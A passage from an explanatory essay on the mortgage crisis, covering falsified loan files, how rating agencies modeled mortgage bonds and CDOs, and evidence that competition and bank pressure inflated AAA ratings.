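Many entries in the loan files were false, although none of the practices described so far required that. Files often omitted a second loan on the same home. If a buyer pays $200,000 for a house with a first mortgage of $160,000 and a hidden second loan of $40,000, the file shows a loan-to-value ratio of 80%, but the buyer has borrowed the full price. After a 5% fall in prices, the buyer appears to have $30,000 of equity but owes $10,000 more than the house is worth.

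Some loan files also listed investors as owner-occupiers, who have more reason to keep paying because they would otherwise lose their own home. Others overstated the borrower's income or the value of the house.

In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) compared what banks told investors about securitized loans with other records. An early version covered 1.9 million loans made between 2005 and 2007, according to SLCG Economic Consulting's *Misrepresentation of Asset Quality in RMBS*. In the published paper, they found false information about the borrower's equity in 7% to 14% of loans. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar loans, and all the reputable banks in the study had sold securities containing them.

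Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, found a much higher rate. About 48% of the loans they studied had at least an unreported second loan, a false claim of owner-occupancy or an overstated appraisal. Such loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent. Misreporting was similarly common in loans with full and low documentation, so full documentation gave little assurance that the file was accurate.

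The two studies' figures differ partly because they counted different things. Griffin and Maturana included inflated appraisals, which researchers can identify only by comparing them with another estimate of the home's value, and that estimate may also be wrong. Hidden second loans are easier to establish. In two-thirds of these cases the same lender had made both loans, so it almost certainly knew about the second one.

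Yavas and Zhu (2024), in *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, found that lenders also failed to report more than 40% of the second loans on mortgages they kept. Among low-documentation loans, the rate of unreported second loans was 47% lower for securitized loans than for similar ones that lenders kept. The desire to deceive investors therefore can't explain all of the missing data. Yavas and Zhu conclude that the misreporting began early, with lenders, whereas Piskorski and his coauthors thought it probably happened later in the chain.

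False entries seem to explain only a small part of the rating errors. If 14% of loans are misreported and default 70% more often than the rest, they raise a pool's default rate by about a tenth. With Griffin and Maturana's figures, the increase is about a quarter. That would raise the older model's predicted default rate for 2006 loans from 7.7% to 9.6%, still far below the actual 33.2%. Even this adjustment probably overstates the effect, because loans made before 2001 must also have contained some false entries, and a model fitted to those loans would already reflect them.

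False entries may have done more damage by adding to the housing boom. Griffin reports that house prices fell by 32.5% in zip codes with a lot of misreporting and by only 5.4% in those with little. He argues that dishonest lenders gave loans to people who could not afford them, which pushed prices up and led to the later crash. He acknowledges that most research on the subject lacks strong evidence of causation. Griffin has a stake in the question. He discloses that he owns a firm that consults on mortgage-fraud cases and another that is a party to litigation against banks.

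The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) responded to an early version of the study by Piskorski and his coauthors. It argued that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions, and so was unlikely to have played a large part in the crisis. Even if that is right, accurate loan files would have changed the ratings. Moody's expected loss for one sample pool rose by more than half when the average loan-to-value ratio rose by ten points. In the example above, the reported ratio is twenty points too low because it omits the hidden loan.

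### Why the agencies did not check

Checking a sample of files would have been fairly cheap. If 10% of a pool's loans contain a false entry that a check would catch, a random sample of 50 loans has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. A sample of 200 would estimate the rate to within about four percentage points. The checker would need outside records, such as property registers, because a false file can look consistent.

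S&P didn't do this work because it feared legal liability, and it relied on sellers' buy-back promises instead. Raiter's group asked S&P's corporate analysts to help score the companies making these promises, which included Countrywide, Washington Mutual, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. Many people considered these companies too big to fail. The corporate group agreed that the scores would improve mortgage ratings but said it had no staff to spare.

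A lender's promise to buy back loans was also least reliable when many borrowers were defaulting, because the lender would then face the most buyback demands and be most likely to run out of money.

Investment banks paid outside firms to examine loans. Griffin, drawing on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report and the banks' settlements with the Justice Department, writes that the banks still put deficient loans into their pools. Investors did not receive the results of the reviews. In a November 2007 email about giving more attention to lenders and other third parties, someone at S&P admitted that the agency "should have been doing this all along". The email is in the Senate hearing record for *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

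### Closing deals before the model changed

S&P revised its LEVELS model again in mid-2006. It did not re-rate older bonds when it changed the model, so a bank that expected a worse result from the new version had good reason to close its deal first. Some in the market thought the change was severe, and in May 2006 S&P received a written warning that its ratings could end up five notches below Moody's, which would kill its residential mortgage business.

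The hearing record also includes a February 2006 email from a team that had been marketing a deal called Comstock before S&P released a test version of its new cash-flow assumptions. The team offered to comply with the assumptions if the deal passed, but said it "will ask for an exception if we fail".

These emails show that banks had a motive to rush deals, and they document one attempt to get around a model change, but they do not show how many banks rushed to have deals rated before the mid-2006 revision. Even a few could have mattered, because the banks with the most to gain were those whose pools the old model had overrated most. The last deals rated under an old model would therefore tend to be among the most overrated.

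## Rating CDOs made from mortgage bonds

To rate a CDO, an agency started from the ratings that the mortgage bonds in its pool already had. Its CDO analysts did not go back to the mortgages themselves, so an overrated RMBS made the CDO look safer too. The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describe the steps at Moody's:

1. Give each bond a default probability based on its rating, and a recovery rate, which is the share of its value that holders would keep after a default. Moody's assumed higher recovery rates for thicker tranches and better-rated bonds.
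2. Assume how strongly the bonds' defaults are correlated, then simulate the pool many times to estimate the probability of each level of loss.
3. Apply the CDO's payment rules to each simulated loss to find what each tranche would lose, and average the results.
4. Compare each tranche's expected loss with Moody's benchmarks and pick the highest rating whose limit it meets.

A committee then set the final rating and could depart from the model. S&P and Fitch followed similar steps but used the probability of default instead of expected loss.

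When an agency rated a CDO, the manager was often still buying bonds, so no one knew exactly what the CDO would own. Moody's modeled such a CDO as a pool of identical bonds with the average rating, recovery rate and correlation that the manager had promised to maintain.

In 2006, S&P's software gave a BBB asset-backed bond only a 0.49% chance of default within three years, according to MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), a study based largely on 87 interviews. The agencies also assumed that such bonds would default less often than corporate bonds with the same rating, as they had in the past.

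### Moody's diversity score

Until mid-2005, Moody's rated mortgage CDOs with a method it called the Binomial Expansion Technique. Gary Witt, a former managing director in its CDO group, explained it to the Commission in *Statement of Gary Witt* (Witt, 2010). Moody's replaced the actual pool of correlated bonds with a smaller number of imaginary, independent ones. That number was the diversity score, *D*. If each imaginary bond defaults with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* defaults is

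P(*k*) = [*D*! / (*k*!(*D* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*D* − *k*)

In Witt's example, a $100 million pool of 100 BBB corporate bonds backs a $70 million senior tranche. Each bond has a 5% chance of default, and Witt assumes for simplicity that a default wipes out the whole bond. With a diversity score of 10, each imaginary bond is worth $10 million, and the senior tranche loses money only if at least four default. The chance of that is about 0.1%, which would earn a rating of about Aa2. With a score of 20, each imaginary bond is worth $5 million, at least seven must default, and the chance falls to about 0.003%, easily low enough for Aaa.

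The rating therefore depended heavily on the diversity score, which depended on the assumed default correlation. By Witt's rule of thumb, a pool's score cannot exceed one divided by the correlation, however many bonds it holds. Moody's assumed a correlation of 14% between mortgage bonds of the same type, so a pool of only one type could score no more than about 7. In the same example, the senior tranche has a 0.38% chance of loss at a score of 7, more than a hundred times its chance at a score of 20.

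CDOs could get higher scores by mixing types of bonds, and the correlations between types were mostly guesses. Moody's acknowledged in its published method of September 2000 that structured bonds had rarely defaulted and that the correlations rested on "a priori views". In the table that Witt reconstructed for the Commission, the correlation between home equity bonds and bonds backed by weaker residential mortgages was only 3%, compared with 7.5% between either of these and credit card bonds. A CDO could thus get a higher score by combining the two kinds of mortgage bonds, which both depended on house prices, than by combining either kind with credit card bonds.

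These assumptions mattered less while CDOs held many kinds of debt. A typical early deal was about one-third RMBS, with the rest in commercial mortgages, credit cards, aircraft leases and other assets. Several of those other assets did badly after 2001, and arrangers turned to mortgages. By 2004, according to MacKenzie, subprime mortgage bonds commonly made up at least three-quarters of the pool.

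### Witt's attempt to change the model

Witt became a managing director in March 2004 and worried that the old method no longer suited such concentrated pools. It accounted for correlation only by modeling fewer bonds, which it treated as independent. His group had no research staff, so he worked nights and weekends to develop an alternative, the correlated binomial, which kept the diversity score but made the imaginary bonds' defaults correlated. When he compared the two methods using the same correlation assumptions, the old one gave much lower expected losses at the Aaa level, so switching would have required more credit support for Aaa tranches.

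Moody's published Witt's method in August 2004 but approved it for mortgage CDOs only if their diversity score was below ten, which was rare. In June 2005 it adopted the Gaussian copula, a model S&P and Fitch already used. Witt had objected that this model gave too little weight to extreme outcomes and relied on simulations in which calculation errors were hard to catch. His concern about errors was reasonable. Coval and colleagues note that in May 2008 Moody's admitted that a bug in one of its models had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of structured products.

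Witt's method would not have prevented the disaster, and he does not say that it would have. He did not foresee the fall in house prices. He considered the Gaussian model an improvement on the old method for most mortgage CDOs, and his own model gave similar results in his tests. Both models started from the same RMBS ratings and required a choice of correlation.

### The Gaussian formula

The Gaussian model gives each bond a score that depends partly on the state of the economy and partly on luck specific to that bond. If *M* stands for the economy and *Z* for the bond's own luck, the score is

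√*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *Z*

Both *M* and *Z* follow the standard bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The bond defaults if its score falls below a threshold, set so that its overall chance of default is *Q*. Once the state of the economy is known, the bond's chance of default is

P(default given *M*) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*Q*) − √*ρ* × *M*) / √(1 − *ρ*)]

Here Φ is the bell-curve function used to calculate pool losses, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If *ρ* is zero, the economy does not affect the chance of default. As *ρ* rises, defaults become rarer in normal times and much more common in bad ones.

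In this formula, *ρ* is the correlation between the bonds' scores, often called the asset correlation. It is larger than the correlation between their defaults. For two bonds that each have a 5% chance of default, an asset correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a default correlation of about 0.1. Moody's new figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 14% in its old method.

The table shows the share of a large pool of bonds that would default if each had a 5% chance overall. The middle column uses a correlation of 0.3, roughly what S&P and Moody's assumed for mortgage bonds of the same type. The last column uses 0.8, which analysts at one agency calculated around 2006.

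| State of the economy | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (*M* = 0) | 5% | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| Bad (*M* = −2) | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| Very bad (*M* = −3) | 5% | 50% | 99% |

The economy is at least as bad as in the second row in about 2% of periods, and at least as bad as in the third in about one period in 740. In ordinary years, a pool with a correlation of 0.8 would have fewer defaults than one with a correlation of 0.3, so a good record would be weak evidence that a pool was safe.

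This difference largely determines how much of a CDO can be AAA. *Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages* (Hull, 2010) puts the five-year default rate for AAA bonds at 0.1%. With *ρ* at 0.3, more than 52% of the pool in the example defaults in the worst 0.1% of cases. If holders recover half of each defaulted bond's value, an AAA tranche needs credit support of about 26%, close to the 24% in the typical CDO described by the Commission's staff. With *ρ* at 0.8, it needs about 50%. If holders recover nothing, which is a real possibility for thin tranches, the required support rises to about 52% with *ρ* at 0.3 and 99% with *ρ* at 0.8.

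### Where 0.3 came from

MacKenzie traces S&P's figure to November 2001, when the agency released its first Gaussian software for CDOs. S&P already assumed an asset correlation of 0.3 between companies in the same industry, partly because this gave results similar to those of an older rule that penalized concentrated pools. One interviewee recalled that S&P had tried to estimate a separate correlation for asset-backed bonds but had too few defaults for a stable estimate. S&P used 0.3 for these bonds as well.

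Moody's started with a correlation of 0.22 between subprime bonds and added about 0.1 if they were issued in the same year. It estimated the starting figure from its own past upgrades and downgrades, which were more common than defaults. But these data partly reflected its analysts' habits. If the analysts were slow to downgrade mortgage bonds, or the bonds had never been through a national fall in house prices, the estimated correlation would be too low. Fitch relied on expert judgment and seems to have used a correlation of 0.55 for subprime bonds. But its model worked in annual steps, so the higher figure may not have produced stricter ratings.

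At the time, an assumed correlation of 0.3 could look cautious. One estimate, based on data from 1995 to 2002, put the correlation between losses on different pools of US mortgages at 0.06. Subprime bonds also made up only 30–40% of a typical CDO of asset-backed bonds in 2001, so the correlation among them mattered less than it would later. MacKenzie found no one who had clearly foreseen the assumption's effects, though one analyst warned in 2003 that the agencies were understating correlation in general.

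S&P's assumed correlation of 0.3 also made the business profitable. An arranger bought BBB bonds that paid fairly high interest, sold mostly AAA bonds that paid less, and kept the difference. One interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage bonds uneconomic. This gave arrangers a strong reason to resist any increase, even if S&P had originally chosen 0.3 for innocent reasons.

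Witt thinks that higher correlations would have been difficult to justify in 2005. The extra interest that investors demanded on Aaa tranches of these CDOs had fallen from more than 0.6 percentage points in 2003 to less than 0.3 by June 2005, which suggested investors considered them safer. This is weak evidence, because many of them relied on the ratings.

### How pooling again magnifies errors

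Coval and colleagues used a simulation to show how sensitive CDO ratings are to mistakes about the underlying assets. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, which corresponds to a BB+ rating, and returned half its value if it defaulted. They set the correlation at 0.20 within each pool and at zero between pools.

They then divided each pool into three tranches. The junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, the mezzanine tranche took losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche took any losses above 12%. The mezzanine tranche had a 2.07% chance of losing money and qualified for a BBB− rating, while the senior tranche qualified for AAA. Next, they pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided the new pool at the same points, much as a CDO did with BBB mortgage bonds. The new mezzanine tranche qualified for AAA, although it consisted entirely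 of claims on BBB− tranches.

They recalculated the ratings for higher default probabilities, leaving the structure unchanged.

| Tranche | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round mezzanine | BBB− | B+ | CCC | CC |
| First-round senior | AAA | AAA | A+ | BBB− |
| Second-round mezzanine | AAA | BBB− | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| Second-round senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B− |

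Raising the default probability from 5% to 7.5% lowers the original bonds' rating by only two notches, from BB+ to BB−, but lowers the second-round mezzanine tranche by nine, from AAA to BBB−. At 10%, that tranche loses half its expected payoff. The first-round senior tranche is much less sensitive. At 10%, its rating falls to A+, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01%.

The second-round mezzanine tranche does so badly because the new pool's losses barely vary around their average. At a default probability of 10%, the first-round mezzanine tranches lose between 8% and 9% of their value on average. The new pool holds 40 of them, with no correlation between them, so it usually loses about the same percentage. The second-round mezzanine tranche absorbs pool losses between 6% and 12%, so it loses about half its value. The second-round senior tranche is still rated AAA at this default probability,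 but it drops to B− once the average loss gets close enough to 12%.

Mistakes about correlation have a similar effect. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.20 to 0.60 lowers the second-round mezzanine tranche's rating from AAA to C and its expected payoff by 25%.

The published results match the Gaussian formula with *ρ* at 0.04, the square of 0.20, which suggests that 0.20 is the weight on the economy rather than the correlation between scores. With *ρ* at 0.20, the first-round mezzanine tranche would lose money about 9% of the time and would not qualify for BBB−. That value would change the exact ratings in the table, but second-round tranches would still be more sensitive than first-round ones.

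An agency would have needed to be almost certain of its inputs to justify the AAA rating on the second-round mezzanine tranche. Suppose it is 99% sure that the default probability is 5% but allows a 1% chance that it is 10%. At 10%, the tranche would lose half its value, so this possibility alone adds about 0.5 percentage points to its expected loss. That is more than 300 times Moody's five-year limit for Aaa and would reduce the rating to Baa1. To keep the Aaa, the agency would have to be at least 99.997% sure that the higher figure was wrong. Coval and colleagues recommend including this uncertainty in the calculation, which would leave far fewer bonds with AAA ratings.

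The agencies had no basis for such confidence about mortgages. Coval and colleagues cite an investment manager's account of a March 2007 call with Fitch, which said its subprime model assumed steadily rising house prices. If prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period, Fitch said, its models would "break down completely", and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. Agencies used ratings like these as the starting point for their CDO models.

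Even a correct AAA rating would not have shown investors whether losses were likely to coincide with a downturn. A senior CDO tranche loses money mainly when the whole economy does badly, whereas a corporate bond with the same chance of default may fail because of one company's mistakes, at a time when the investor's other assets are doing well. Investors should therefore have demanded more interest on senior CDO tranches than on equally rated corporate bonds.

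### Why BBB mortgage bonds failed together

The simulation by Coval and colleagues is favorable to CDOs because it assumes that the 40 pools are independent. Hull and White (2010) relaxed that assumption in *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages*. They gave each mortgage pool two sources of correlation, one shared with all the other pools and one specific to that pool. The shared part is a fraction, *α*, of the total. If *α* is 0, the pools are independent, as Coval and colleagues assumed, and if it is 1, they all have the same default rate.

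*α* was probably high for mortgage pools, because many already held loans from across the country and a national fall in house prices would affect them all. Hull also cites research showing that default correlations rise in bad times, which are the times that matter for an AAA rating.

The BBB tranches were also thin, which made this worse. Hull considers tranches that take losses between 4% and 5% of a mortgage pool. If lenders recover 75% of the value of each defaulted loan, such a tranche is untouched when 16% of the mortgages default and worthless when 20% do. A national downturn that raises default rates from 15% to 21% in 100 similar pools therefore wipes out all 100 tranches.

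In the extreme case, where tranches are infinitely thin and *α* is 1, a CDO loses either nothing or everything. Its senior and junior tranches then fail together, so all of them should have the same BBB rating as the bonds in the pool. A pool of BBB corporate bonds differs because companies often fail for reasons specific to them and their bondholders usually recover something. Even if the agencies were right about the default probability of every BBB mortgage bond, they could still have been wrong to treat a pool of them like a pool of corporate bonds.

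### Which AAA ratings were defensible

Hull and White calculated how much credit support would keep a tranche's chance of loss over five years at or below 0.1%. For RMBS, the result was often close to what the agencies had required. With a mortgage default rate of 10%, a *ρ* of 0.20 and a fixed recovery rate, an AAA tranche needed support of 13.6%. If recoveries fell as defaults rose, it needed 26.6%. Actual AAA tranches usually had between 15% and 25%. Hull and White concluded that these ratings were "not totally unreasonable", although combining falling recoveries with more frequent extreme outcomes raised the requirement to 46.3%.

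The table shows how much credit support an AAA tranche of a CDO made from BBB mortgage bonds needed in the Gaussian model, with *ρ* at 0.10 and a fixed recovery rate.

| Shared part of the correlation (*α*) | Support needed if 5% of mortgages are expected to default | Support needed if 10% are expected to default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 29.7% |
| 0.25 | 16.1% | 62.3% |
| 0.50 | 36.2% | 89.7% |
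| 0.75 | 66.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.95 | 98.3% | 99.9% |

A CDO with 24% credit support meets the standard in only two of these ten cases. In both, the expected default rate is 5% and the mortgage pools have little in common. A 5% default rate was a defensible assumption in 2005, since Hull puts past default rates on subprime mortgages at about 5% or less. It was much harder to defend the assumption that the pools had little in common. In the version of the model with more frequent extreme outcomes and falling recoveries, the required support was at least 80% in every case. It was often 100%, which means that no tranche of any size deserved an AAA rating.

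Hull and White concluded that the AAA ratings on these CDOs could not be justified, and the bonds' later performance was consistent with their conclusion. Just under 10% of Aaa RMBS from 2006 eventually failed to repay all their principal, compared with more than 80% of Aaa CDO bonds.

### Separate groups for mortgages and CDOs

MacKenzie argues that the agencies missed the problem partly because of how they divided the work. One group rated mortgage bonds and another rated CDOs. When CDOs began to hold mortgage bonds, the CDO group used the mortgage group's ratings, just as it had always used the corporate group's ratings of companies. Each group followed its usual methods, and neither was responsible for working out what a fall in house prices would do to the whole structure.

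The agencies counted the benefits of diversification twice. The analysts who rated mortgage bonds treated a pool as safer because its loans came from many parts of the country. The analysts who rated CDOs then treated the CDO as safer still because it combined many such pools, although diversification within the pools had already removed most of the risk it could.

An experiment at one agency in about 2006 showed how large the error was. Out of curiosity, some of its CDO specialists applied a simple Gaussian model to the mortgages themselves, adjusted it to match the usual ratings of mortgage bonds, and calculated how often different BBB tranches would fail together. They found a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote up the result because they considered their method simplistic and were not responsible for rating mortgage CDOs at the time.

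MacKenzie supports this explanation by comparing CDOs made from mortgage bonds with CDOs that held tranches of other CDOs backed by corporate debt. In the corporate deals, the same group rated both layers and looked through to the underlying companies. This made the deals less profitable, and their market stayed much smaller. If the agencies had cared only about fees, they would have had the same reason to skip this analysis.

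The comparison isn't conclusive, because modeling the underlying companies was also far easier than modeling the underlying mortgages. A hundred mortgage bonds backed by 4,000 loans each would involve 400,000 loans, and the people MacKenzie interviewed still thought modeling them all together was impractical. But the specialists' shortcut cast doubt on the 0.3 figure without requiring data on every loan. Goldman Sachs began modeling mortgage CDOs in a broadly similar way in about 2006, and its results also seem to have been more pessimistic than those of the standard method.

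The high CDO ratings also weakened an independent check on mortgage lending. The traditional buyers of BBB mortgage bonds stood to lose money early if borrowers defaulted, and many studied the loans closely. As late as 2001 to 2003, they might have up to a week to examine the loan data and could demand changes to the pool before buying. By 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of newly issued BBB subprime tranches. Their managers often had less than a day to look at the loans and had to buy something to complete the deal and earn their fees.

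## How fees and competition affected the final rating

After a model produced a result, people at the agency decided what rating to publish, and the bank selling the deal could argue with them first. Michalek (2010), who worked as a lawyer from 1999 to 2007 in the Moody's group that rated CDOs, described this process to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in *Statement of Richard Michalek*.

A bank first asked one of the group's managers, informally, whether Moody's could rate a proposed deal. If the answer was encouraging, Moody's usually assigned a quantitative analyst to check the bank's model and a lawyer to check that the contracts matched it. The bank wanted to be sure of the rating before it agreed on a price with investors, so a committee first met to confirm that Moody's could give the requested rating. Once the price and terms were final, another committee authorized the rating.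 The whole process took four to eight weeks for a typical CDO of corporate debt, and much less for a repeat of an earlier deal.

Some discretion was reasonable, because no model covered everything that mattered, such as the skill of a CDO's manager. But discretion also made the published methods less binding. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) quotes an internal S&P email whose writer called the agency's approach "inherently flexible and subjective" and therefore doubted that the agency could claim to comply with its published methods.

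A rating agency earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. That fee was about $500,000 for a CDO of average size, according to *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013). A bank that disliked the likely rating could pay a small fee to end the contract, and investors would never learn the agency's opinion. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) cites the New York attorney general's finding that agencies received nothing for their initial reviews of the loan pools behind mortgage bonds.

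### Pressure from the banks

Michalek testified that Brian Clarkson, who ran structured finance at Moody's, visited the largest banks to hear their complaints and then called in the CDO group's lawyers one at a time. Clarkson told Michalek that the group rated 92% to 96% of deals in its market and that he wanted to keep its share at 95% or more. He also said that banks found Michalek difficult because he made too many comments on their contracts. He described firing a manager whom clients considered too rigid, then asked why he shouldn't fire Michalek too. By Michalek's account, Clarkson did add that Moody's must not compromise its standards. Michalek received a smaller bonus that year and began making fewer comments.

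Several banks asked Moody's to take Michalek off their deals, and Moody's did. The banks preferred a colleague who gave the contracts only a cursory review. In 2002 or 2003, Michalek compared how the ratings on his own deals and on his colleague's had changed, and found that his colleague's had done markedly worse. He acknowledged that this could have been luck, or that the most aggressive banks could have sought the colleague out.

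The analysts also had less time for each deal. In 1999 the group had seven lawyers and rated 40 to 60 deals a year, or at most nine per lawyer. In 2006 it had about twelve lawyers and rated more than 600 deals, or about 50 per lawyer.

A deal could still go ahead after a rating agency refused to rate it. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's team that rated CDOs of mortgage bonds, told the Commission that he managed to turn down only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

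These accounts come from former employees, and Moody's had eliminated Michalek's job. They show that the pressure existed, but not how often it changed a rating. Most of what Michalek describes concerns the review of contracts, not the size of the AAA tranche. Economists have used data on thousands of deals to look for effects on the ratings.

### Shopping and catering

Competition can inflate ratings in two ways. In rating shopping, each agency gives its honest opinion and the bank buys the most favorable ones. In rating catering, an agency loosens its standards to win or keep the business.

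Ratings shopping does little harm if investors insist on enough ratings. Suppose an AAA tranche needs credit support of 20%, and three honest agencies estimate this figure with independent errors that have a standard deviation of two percentage points. If investors require only one rating, the bank picks the most lenient agency, and the tranche has 18.3% support on average. If they require two, the tranche must also satisfy the agency with the middle estimate, and average support is 20%. If they require all three, average support is 21.7%.

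This protection disappears if the agencies make the same mistake or cater to the bank. An agency that would have required 20% support may accept 18% once it learns that a rival will, because the bank could otherwise drop it. The deal then has two AAA ratings but only the support that the more lenient agency required.

Griffin and colleagues worked out what each explanation predicts.

| Evidence | If banks only shopped | If agencies catered |
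|---|---|---|
| Deals with one rating or two | Deals with two ratings do better | A second rating gives no extra assurance |
| AAA beyond what the agency's model supports | Unrelated to a rival's view of the deal | Larger when a rival is more lenient |
| Later downgrades | Unrelated to the amount of extra AAA | More severe where the agency allowed more |

### Whether a second rating helped

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, examined 30,499 tranches, most of them mortgage bonds, in the pools of 534 CDOs. By January 2008, the agencies had downgraded 12.8% of the tranches with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. Tranches of different types and years tended to have different numbers of ratings, so these raw rates are weak evidence against shopping. After accounting for type and year, tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points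 more likely to be downgraded than those with three. For AAA tranches, the gap was 13.8 points, but the 7.7-point gap between AAA tranches with one rating and those with two could have been due to chance.

Tranches that only S&P had rated were the most likely to be downgraded. Banks might have sought out S&P alone because its model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries default independently, which often let a deal reach its target rating with less credit support than other agencies would have required. When S&P changed its criteria in December 2005, it warned that it might downgrade tranches from 18 deals, 14 of which had ratings only from S&P.

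This kind of shopping can explain only a small part of the collapse, because about 86% of the tranches that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied had two or three ratings and only 6% had one. If the tranches with one rating had been 6.1 percentage points less likely to be downgraded, the overall downgrade rate would have fallen from 17.7% to about 17.3%.

Griffin and colleagues studied the AAA tranches of 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, rather than the bonds in the CDOs' pools. About 85% of the AAA debt by value had ratings from both Moody's and S&P. When both agencies rated a tranche and at least one rated it AAA, the other nearly always did too.

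Investors seem to have valued a second rating, accepting about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points less interest when both agencies had rated a deal. On an average AAA tranche, even the lower figure was worth about $1.5 million to the seller, three times the cost of a rating. But compared with CDOs rated by both agencies, those rated by only one had 63% to 72% lower odds of an "event of default", meaning a missed payment or another breach of preset conditions.

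Banks chose how many ratings to buy, so neither study is a controlled test. CDOs rated by only one of Moody's and S&P made up 11% of the sample and may have been unusual in ways the data do not capture. The studies also cover different periods. Benmelech and Dlugosz stopped in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues followed ratings until mid-2010. Still, if the agencies had judged these CDOs honestly and independently, those that satisfied both should not have done so much worse than those rated by only one.

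### AAA tranches larger than the model supported

The most direct evidence comes from comparing ratings with the agencies' own models. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) made this comparison for 916 CDOs, using results from S&P's main model. An earlier version of the study (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reported that the AAA share of a deal was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model supported.

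S&P added the most to the AAA share supported by its model in deals where that share was smallest. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model-supported shares, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6%, but the actual share was 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest, the actual share was 85.3%, almost exactly what the model supported. AAA tranches therefore varied much less in size than the model implied. The manager's experience, insurance and extra collateral did not explain the additions, and deals with larger additions were later downgraded more severely.

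Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only S&P's default standard for AA. Combining this shortfall with the additions, they calculated that the average AAA tranche had only enough credit support for a BBB rating.

That calculation may be somewhat harsh. S&P's main model estimated how many of a CDO's assets would default, and a separate analysis covered the deal's cash flows. Excess spread can absorb losses, so some of the extra AAA could have been legitimate. But excess spread did not explain which deals got the largest AAA additions either.

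To find out whether competition was responsible, Griffin and colleagues compared the two agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs that both had rated. The agencies' default probabilities differed by 30% on average and their default correlations by 57%. Running both sets of assumptions through S&P's model produced AAA shares that differed by an average of six percentage points, and Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63% of cases. Yet the agencies usually gave the same tranches AAA ratings.

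Each agency allowed more AAA beyond what its own model supported when its rival's model supported a larger AAA share. S&P added about seven percentage points when Moody's model supported an AAA share ten points larger than S&P's model did, and Moody's added about 3.5 points when the gap was reversed.

Part of this pattern could be arithmetic. Suppose that AAA tranches always made up 80% of a deal, whatever the models implied. If S&P's model supported only 70% for one deal, S&P would appear to add ten points. Moody's model would probably support a larger AAA share than S&P's, because S&P's result was unusually low. The two gaps would therefore tend to rise together even if S&P knew nothing about Moody's result. Griffin and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for S&P's own estimate of the collateral's risk. This and other controls lowered the estimated effect from eleven points to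 seven.

S&P's results also tended to move toward Moody's when S&P was the more lenient agency and had no competitive reason to move. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers usually designed deals around Moody's model, and actual AAA shares were closer to Moody's results than to S&P's. Alternatively, S&P may have considered information outside its model that happened to bring it closer to Moody's view. Moody's behavior fits the catering explanation better. When Griffin and colleagues looked only at differences in collateral assumptions, Moody's made larger additions if S&P was more lenient, but not if S&P was stricter.

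Later downgrades help to test whether the agencies had good reasons for departing from their models. If the additions had reflected useful information, deals with larger additions should not have been more likely to be downgraded. But an increase of one standard deviation in S&P's addition was associated with 93% higher odds of a downgrade by S&P, and for Moody's the odds were 32% to 42% higher. S&P also tended to downgrade a CDO further than Moody's did if it had originally considered the collateral riskier than Moody's had, as though it had returned to its first opinion. Griffin and Tang (2011) report in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* that S&P's surveillance group used stricter assumptions than the group that issued the ratings.

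These results are strong evidence that the additions made ratings worse, but weaker evidence about anyone's motives. An analyst who sincerely overestimated a CDO manager's skill would also approve additions that led to downgrades. Honest error is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern because the additions were linked to the rival's leniency, but that link can't show which additions an analyst made to keep a client.

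### Credit support did not keep up with risk

Ashcraft and colleagues looked for changes in rating standards over time in 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals, nearly 90% of those issued between 2001 and 2007. To measure the risk an agency could have seen when it rated a deal, they built a simple default model and refitted it every six months, using only data from before the deals being assessed. They compared each deal's AAA credit support with its predicted defaults and other features, such as insurance.

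With this adjustment, the agencies' standards tightened from 2001 to the end of 2004 and then loosened. Between early 2005 and mid-2007, risk-adjusted support fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. These were large declines, since actual support over the whole period averaged 17.6% and 6.9% respectively. They occurred because the agencies kept actual support roughly level while the loans became riskier.

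About half of the decline in support relative to risk came from slower growth in house prices, which led the default model to predict more defaults. An agency might have ignored the slowdown on principle, because raters often try to look past temporary swings in the economy. That would not explain the rest of the decline, since support still fell relative to risk when Ashcraft and colleagues held price growth constant.

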